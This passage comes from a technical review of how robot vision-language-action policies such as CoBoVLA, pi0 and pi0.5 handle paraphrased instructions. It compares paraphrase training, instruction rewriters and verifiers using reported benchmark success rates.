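Training on paraphrases helped SmolVLA, but much less than one might expect from CoBoVLA's results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the narrow channel, because the two policies also differ in their encoders, planners and action modules.

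The last two rows are a closer comparison. Discrete codes raised success by about 11 points on both kinds of instruction, so the drop under paraphrase was almost the same with them (16 points) as without them (16.5). The codes seem to have made the policy better overall rather than less sensitive to rewording. Each version had only one training run, so this conclusion is tentative.

Other ablations concerned movement rather than language. Averaging overlapping predictions raised success on original instructions from 80.5% to 88.0%. Two further changes together added 3 points, but neither gain could be clearly distinguished from chance.

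### When training and test paraphrases overlap

A policy trained on generated paraphrases may do well because the test contains the same sentences or very similar ones. Li and colleagues' main test used paraphrases from the training set. They also tested on new paraphrases, which avoids this problem, but LLMs from the same company wrote both sets. The new set was also easier, since OpenVLA scored 10 points higher on it before the extra training.

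Arora and colleagues removed 74 generated sentences that exactly matched ones in LIBERO-Para, but sentences that differed by one word could remain. Their prompts also asked for synonyms, polite requests, questions, hints and statements of need, which are nearly the same categories as LIBERO-Para's. The encoder was trained on over a hundred paraphrases of each of the ten test instructions.

One result suggests that the encoder may be much better at handling paraphrases that resemble its training data. Some copies of LIBERO contain different wordings for five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, such as "open the middle layer of the drawer". CoBoVLA succeeded in 46 of 50 episodes with the standard wordings and only 28 of 50 with these, a drop of 36 percentage points and more than three times its drop on LIBERO-Para. However, five wordings are too few for a general conclusion, and "middle layer of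 the drawer" is an odd phrase.

A stricter test would use words, as well as sentences, that were left out of training. Researchers could train with "cupboard" and test with "sideboard", as in the GR00T experiment. They could also collect test instructions from people who have never seen the original sentences.

### Comparing CoBoVLA with other policies

CoBoVLA's 81.1% is higher than the 76.0% that Kim and colleagues measured for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but the two scores come from different tests. One test had fewer runs per paraphrase, but with over 4,000 episodes, that matters less than the difference in training. CoBoVLA's encoder was trained on paraphrases of the test instructions, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was trained only on the originals.

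Arora and colleagues collected extra training data from 20 of the 50 starting positions used in the test. This overlap probably had little effect, because success on the original instructions was still 90.3% when they excluded those positions.

The CoBoVLA paper doesn't test a simpler alternative, which is to match each paraphrase to one of the ten original instructions and give that instruction to a strong existing policy. If the matching were right 84.5% of the time, like CoBoVLA's encoder, and the policy succeeded 98% of the time on original instructions, the combination would succeed about 83% of the time. A good sentence classifier might therefore be enough on this benchmark. It would be less useful for a robot whose users can ask for tasks outside a fixed list.

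### Costs and new tasks

None of these methods needs people to record new demonstrations. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning took about an hour. Training all of CoBoVLA took about 8.5 hours on a laptop's graphics processor, and its developers can retrain the language part in just over an hour using only text. CAST requires more preparation, including a policy that can already generate the new movements.

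Training on paraphrases doesn't have to reduce success on the original instructions by much. OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell by 4.0 points, but it also fell by 2.8 points in a control with extra training and no paraphrases, and both changes could be chance. OpenVLA-OFT lost 3.2 points on LIBERO-Goal, and its control lost 2.8. SmolVLA lost 16 points, but without a control it's unclear whether the paraphrases or the extra training caused this. CoBoVLA's success rate of 91.4% is 6.5 points below the 97.9% that Kim and colleagues measured for OpenVLA-OFT.

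Learning new wordings doesn't teach a robot new tasks. TREAD helped somewhat with familiar instructions in new scenes, raising success on single-goal tasks by 6 points for π0-FAST and 15 for Octo. CAST addresses new tasks more directly because it adds new pairs of instructions and movements.

CoBoVLA can follow some sentences that combine two familiar tasks. It completed both tasks in 78 of 160 episodes (48.8%), while SmolVLA didn't complete even the first task in any of its 80 episodes. A scripted movement returned CoBoVLA's arm to its starting position between tasks. Arora and colleagues had also used practice runs of the same 16 task pairs to teach the planner when a task was finished. The robot failed all 20 episodes in which it had to open a drawer and then move an object, usually because the arm pushed the drawer shut.

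A new single task, such as putting the cream cheese on the plate, would be harder. The encoder has learned from new combinations of objects and places, but the planner and action module were trained on demonstrations of only ten tasks.

The narrow channel can also remove information the user wanted to convey. CoBoVLA's training rewards it for giving paraphrases the same codes, and LIBERO-Para counts "gently put the bowl on the plate" as a paraphrase of the version without "gently". If both sentences get the same codes, the robot can't move more gently when asked to.

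## Rewording the instruction before the robot acts

Users of a robot policy often can't retrain it because they lack the training data or computing power. They can instead reword each request in a way the policy handles well. BINDIntent does this for text-based household agents by replacing unfamiliar object names. Tools for VLAs have to deal with whole sentences and camera images.

### How much one word can change

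*Rephrase Before You Act* (October 2026) measures in simulation how sensitive two policies are to wording. One is the π0 that Fang and colleagues had fine-tuned on paraphrases for *From Intention to Execution*. It attempts tabletop tasks in SIMPLER (also called SimplerEnv), the simulator used in OpenVLA's Coke-can test. The other is a π0.5 fine-tuned on the four standard LIBERO suites.

The first measure compares sentences that differ by one edit, with 72 attempts per sentence for π0 and 50 for π0.5:

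| Edit | Policy | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| "stove" to "hot plate" | π0.5 | from 100% to 2% |
| "plate" to "dish" | π0.5 | −56 points |
| "plate" to "dish" | π0 | −19 points |
| "Pepsi" to "pepsi" | π0 | +44 points |
| "eggplant" to "purple eggplant" | π0 | +61 points on one task, −30 on another |

These striking cases came from a search and are not typical. For π0.5, 44% of the sentence pairs for tasks in the fine-tuning data had a statistically significant gap of at least 18 points. For other tasks, only 5% did, about what chance would produce.

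The second measure is how much the best wording would help. A VLM writes 16 rephrasings of a task, the simulator scores them, and the VLM uses the scores to write more, for three rounds. With the original instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on test tasks with nouns absent from its robot training than on tasks with familiar nouns. The best wordings cut the gap to 3 points. The researchers retested these wordings on starting layouts that the search hadn't used, so lucky picks don't explain the result. Much of π0's apparent trouble with new objects therefore came from the names used for them in the instructions.

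### From scores to rules

Searching for the best wording takes many simulated attempts at the task itself, which a user with a new request can't provide. *Rephrase Before You Act* therefore turns the scores from some tasks into rules for others:

1. The researchers scored 5,453 combinations of task and wording. For eight simulated tasks, the score was π0's success rate. Another 208 tasks existed only as recordings, so the score was the error in the predicted gripper opening, a rough substitute (its correlation with success was 0.54).
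2. Claude read the scores and wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than "dish" and changing "onto" to "on".
3. When a user makes a request, Gemini 3.5 Flash analyses the sentence and the first camera image in writing. A second model then uses this analysis and the rules to rewrite the sentence.
4. The policy receives the new sentence and keeps it for the whole attempt.

(The paper counts 228 tasks in the evidence, but eight and 208 make 216. The difference equals the 12 test tasks, which the researchers say they kept out.)

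Suppose a user tells π0.5 to "switch on the hot plate". In the scored sentences for LIBERO, "hot plate" failed wherever it appeared, so the rules replace it with "stove". The second model changes the noun and can keep the verb, so π0.5 receives "switch on the stove". The measured success rate is 2% with the original instruction and 100% with the reworded one.

### Success before and after

The researchers tested π0 on the 12 tasks with three sets of wordings. One set came from 37 people, aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each completed task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. They never saw the original instruction, so their wording was freer than the crowdworkers' in the study by Moskalenko and colleagues.

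These are the results with Claude as the second model. The last two columns are recomputed from the paper's relative gains.

| Source of the wording | Sentences | Unchanged | Rewritten without the rules | Rewritten with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 363 | 23.0% | 25.2% | 28.0% |
| VLM, natural | 186 | 26.0% | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| VLM, deliberately convoluted | 72 | 24.5% | 24.4% | 30.9% |

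The rules helped with all three sets, though on the VLM's natural wordings most of the gain came from rewriting alone. Success on people's requests rose 5 points but stayed well below the 36.1% that π0 reached with the original instructions, though that baseline uses only 12 sentences. The table also covers only the best of three kinds of rulebook, so it may slightly overstate the gains.

On LIBERO, the same procedure raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks in the fine-tuning data. Nearly all of this gain may come from replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove", which raised success by 45 points on about nine test sentences. If all nine were among the 100 sentences for these tasks, that replacement alone would raise the average by 4 points. The tasks were new to the rewriter, but the evidence it used already contained the word "stove".

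### Several wordings and a verifier

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that keeps several rewordings of its instruction, so it doesn't depend on a single one being right before it moves. GPT-4o writes eight rewordings from the instruction and the first image. At every decision, the policy proposes five movement sequences for each rewording, and a separate network, the verifier, scores all 40.

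The verifier, called CoVer, turns the image $o$ and the user's own instruction $\ell$ into one vector, and the robot's recent movements $h$ and a proposed movement $a_{k,j}$ into another. The score is the similarity of the two:

$$s_{k,j} = \langle f(o, \ell),\, g(h, a_{k,j}) \rangle$$

Here $k$ numbers the rephrasings and $j$ the movements proposed for each. The system averages the scores for each rephrasing,

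$$S_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{k,j}$$

with $M = 5$, picks the rephrasing with the highest average, and executes that rephrasing's highest-scoring movement. Kwok and colleagues trained the verifier on recorded demonstrations with paraphrased instructions, rewarding high scores for matching pairs and low scores for mismatched ones.

They tested it on seven SIMPLER tasks, each with one difficult instruction from Embodied Red Teaming:

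| Policy | Four familiar tasks | Three tasks with new objects and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rephrasing | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 trained on paraphrases | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with the verifier | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π0 trained on paraphrases, with the verifier | 65.5% | 62.0% |

The averages for the random rephrasing hide large changes in both directions. Success rose from 27% to 41% on putting a spoon on a towel, but fell from 17% to 1% on stacking blocks, where the rephrasing was "Put the grassy block on top of the yellow piece," so rewording without a check is clearly risky. Still, this baseline uses only one rephrasing per task, and the verifier chooses among movements as well as wordings. Running the verifier with only the user's sentence would show how much the rephrasings add.

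On three tasks in PolaRiS, another simulated benchmark, the verifier raised π0.5's average success rate from 3.8% to 13.1%. Most of the gain came from scrubbing a pan, where the success rate rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. On two tasks with a physical arm, Kwok and colleagues report gains of 30 and 60 points over the π0 trained on paraphrases.

*Rephrase Before You Act* found that the verifier instead lowered success on its 12 tasks, from 24.5% to 21.6% with convoluted wordings and from 26.0% to 22.8% with the VLM's natural ones. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, but they reproduced the published baseline with the verifier switched off. They used 258 sentences, compared with seven in the original SIMPLER test, so that test's large gains probably don't extend to most wordings.

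### Computing time

The verifier adds only about 8 milliseconds per decision, but generating the extra movements takes much longer. On a high-end graphics card, π0.5 takes 56 milliseconds to generate one proposal, while generating and scoring 16 proposals takes 453 milliseconds and 32 takes 873. At that rate, the 40 proposals in the SIMPLER set-up would take about 1.1 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for slow tabletop work, but it would be a problem when objects are moving. Writing the eight rephrasings takes another 11 seconds at the start.

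The rule-based rewriter adds no delay once the robot is moving. Rewriting the instruction beforehand takes about 4 seconds with a small local model (Qwen3.5-9B) applying the rules, 13 seconds with Claude and 20 seconds with Gemini.

### Contrast with vision alone

A third approach keeps the user's sentence and strengthens its effect. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, use the same kind of formula as Counterfactual Action Guidance, exaggerating the difference between the policy's output with the instruction and without it. A coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary policy. Unlike Fang and colleagues, they tested the method on paraphrases. These are success rates on LIBERO-Goal:

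| Rewording | π0 | π0 with contrast | π0.5 | π0.5 with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synonyms | 91.4% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Irrelevant context added | 55.8% | 59.0% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Names replaced by descriptions | 7.4% | 11.4% | 30.4% | 26.4% |
| Action spelled out in steps | 28.4% | 40.2% | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Other objects mentioned | 42.4% | 46.0% | 68.6% | 77.6% |

The rates are consistent with 500 episodes each, so most of these differences are weak evidence. The clear gains are 12 points for π0 on spelled-out steps and 9 for π0.5 when the sentence mentions other objects. Contrast helped little with descriptions such as "the sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks". This makes sense, because strengthening a phrase's effect doesn't help if the policy can't connect the phrase with the bottle.

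Training π0 on paraphrases, the other half of the method, raised its average over the five rewordings from 45.1% to 66.8%. Contrast alone raised it to 49.3%.

Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from the formula. With a blank instruction, the formula has no difference to exaggerate, so it should change nothing. Yet π0's success with blank instructions, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, rose from 25.2% to 63.4%. It stayed between 63% and 66% as $\gamma$ went from 1.25 to 3, which suggests that the "contrast" policy had different parameters from the baseline. Zhan and colleagues would need to run both policies with identical parameters to isolate the formula's effect.

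Too much contrast lowers success on the original instructions. Raising $\gamma$ from 1.25 to 3 cut π0's success rate from 92.5% to 82.0%, though π0.5 lost only about 1 point.

### Rewriting that changes the task

The rephrasings in Kwok and colleagues' appendix show how easily a rewriter can change an instruction's meaning. Given "Set the green squash straight on the patterned cloth", GPT-4o wrote "Place the green squash upright on the blue plate." Three of its eight rephrasings replaced the cloth with a plate.

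Scoring movements against the user's own words gives some protection against this, because a movement towards a plate should match "cloth" badly. But in a test with correct movements and randomly chosen ones, about 23% of the movements the verifier accepted were wrong.

Such errors can be rare. In *VLA Grounder*, Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter by rewarding it when a frozen policy completed the task. They used a model to check 6,416 rewritten commands, and it flagged 1.1% for changing the object or destination. That model came from the same Qwen3.5 family as the rewriter, so it may have missed some of the rewriter's mistakes.

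A rewriter can also lose information by simplifying. *Think Only When Needed* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts requests to a fixed form: "put", an object, a relation and a target. When this form dropped clauses about drawers, cabinets or relative locations, success fell from 20 of 30 episodes to none.

Even a faithful rewrite can make a good instruction worse. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, rewriting the original instructions without the rules lowered π0's success from 36.1% to 30.5%, although with only 12 sentences the drop could be due to chance.

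In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) therefore combined a rewriter, which gives π0.5 updated instructions throughout a task, with a second model trained to predict when rewording would help. When the rewriter always reworded the instruction, success in simulation averaged 70.9%. Keeping the user's words whenever the second model predicted no benefit raised this to 75.0%.

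A stricter threshold, set using examples in which rewording had lowered success, then made the system more cautious. It still reworded the instruction in 9.3% of the cases where doing so lowered success, down from 38.9%, and average success rose slightly, to 76.0%. The threshold reliably limits this harm only if new situations resemble the examples used to set it.

### Knowing which wordings work

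A rewriter needs information about which instructions its particular policy can follow, because general advice about clear wording isn't enough. Adding a colour helped π0 with some unfamiliar objects, such as a keyboard (+42 points for "black keyboard"), but hurt it with a familiar plate (−22 points for "yellow plate"). In the LIBERO comparisons, adding a colour never helped π0.5.

An LLM may not need to see the fine-tuning instructions to write a good rulebook, and trial results seem to have helped it more. The best rulebooks for π0 came from an LLM that saw scored wordings for tasks outside the fine-tuning data but not the list of fine-tuning instructions. Rulebooks based on the fine-tuning tasks did worse even though the LLM had that list, possibly because many of their scores came from the gripper measure.

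A sentence the model was trained on isn't always the best choice either. In one comparison, π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove", a LIBERO-Goal training instruction. The test presumably used a different scene, where the model had not been trained on a movement for that instruction.

A rewriter trained on one policy's successes can also help another policy. When Shodiev and colleagues trained their rewriter on OpenVLA's successes and used it with π0, average success on two sets of tasks rose from 20.6% to 29.7%. With a rewriter trained on π0's own successes, it reached 26.8%. Both rewriters often describe objects by visible features such as colour, which may explain why the same rewriter could help two policies.

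### When the policy ignores the words

Rewording an instruction cannot redirect a policy that ignores which object the instruction names. Zhou, Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT short instructions for LIBERO scenes. It completed the original task in 497 of 500 episodes with the correct instruction, and in the same number when the instruction named the wrong object. A rewriter could therefore make a mistake as serious as naming the wrong object in these scenes without lowering the success rate.

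The same policy was still sensitive to the form of the instruction. Adding text after the instruction cut success to 0 of 500 attempts, whether the text was relevant or meaningless. Removing the extra text would restore success, but the robot still wouldn't be following the request.

This makes their result on a physical arm hard to interpret. Rewriting one request into the short form raised π0.5's success from 79 to 118 of 150 trials. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but every trial used the same request, object and destination. Asking for one of the other objects in the same scenes would show whether the rewritten sentence made the robot follow the words or only made its usual movement more reliable.

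π0.5 offers a less extreme case. On LIBERO tasks outside its fine-tuning data, it succeeded 52% of the time with the original instructions and 48% with convoluted ones, so it had almost nothing for a rewriter to recover. The rules from *Rephrase Before You Act* made no measurable difference there. But the best wordings from the search reached 66%, which means that π0.5 wasn't ignoring language completely on these tasks.
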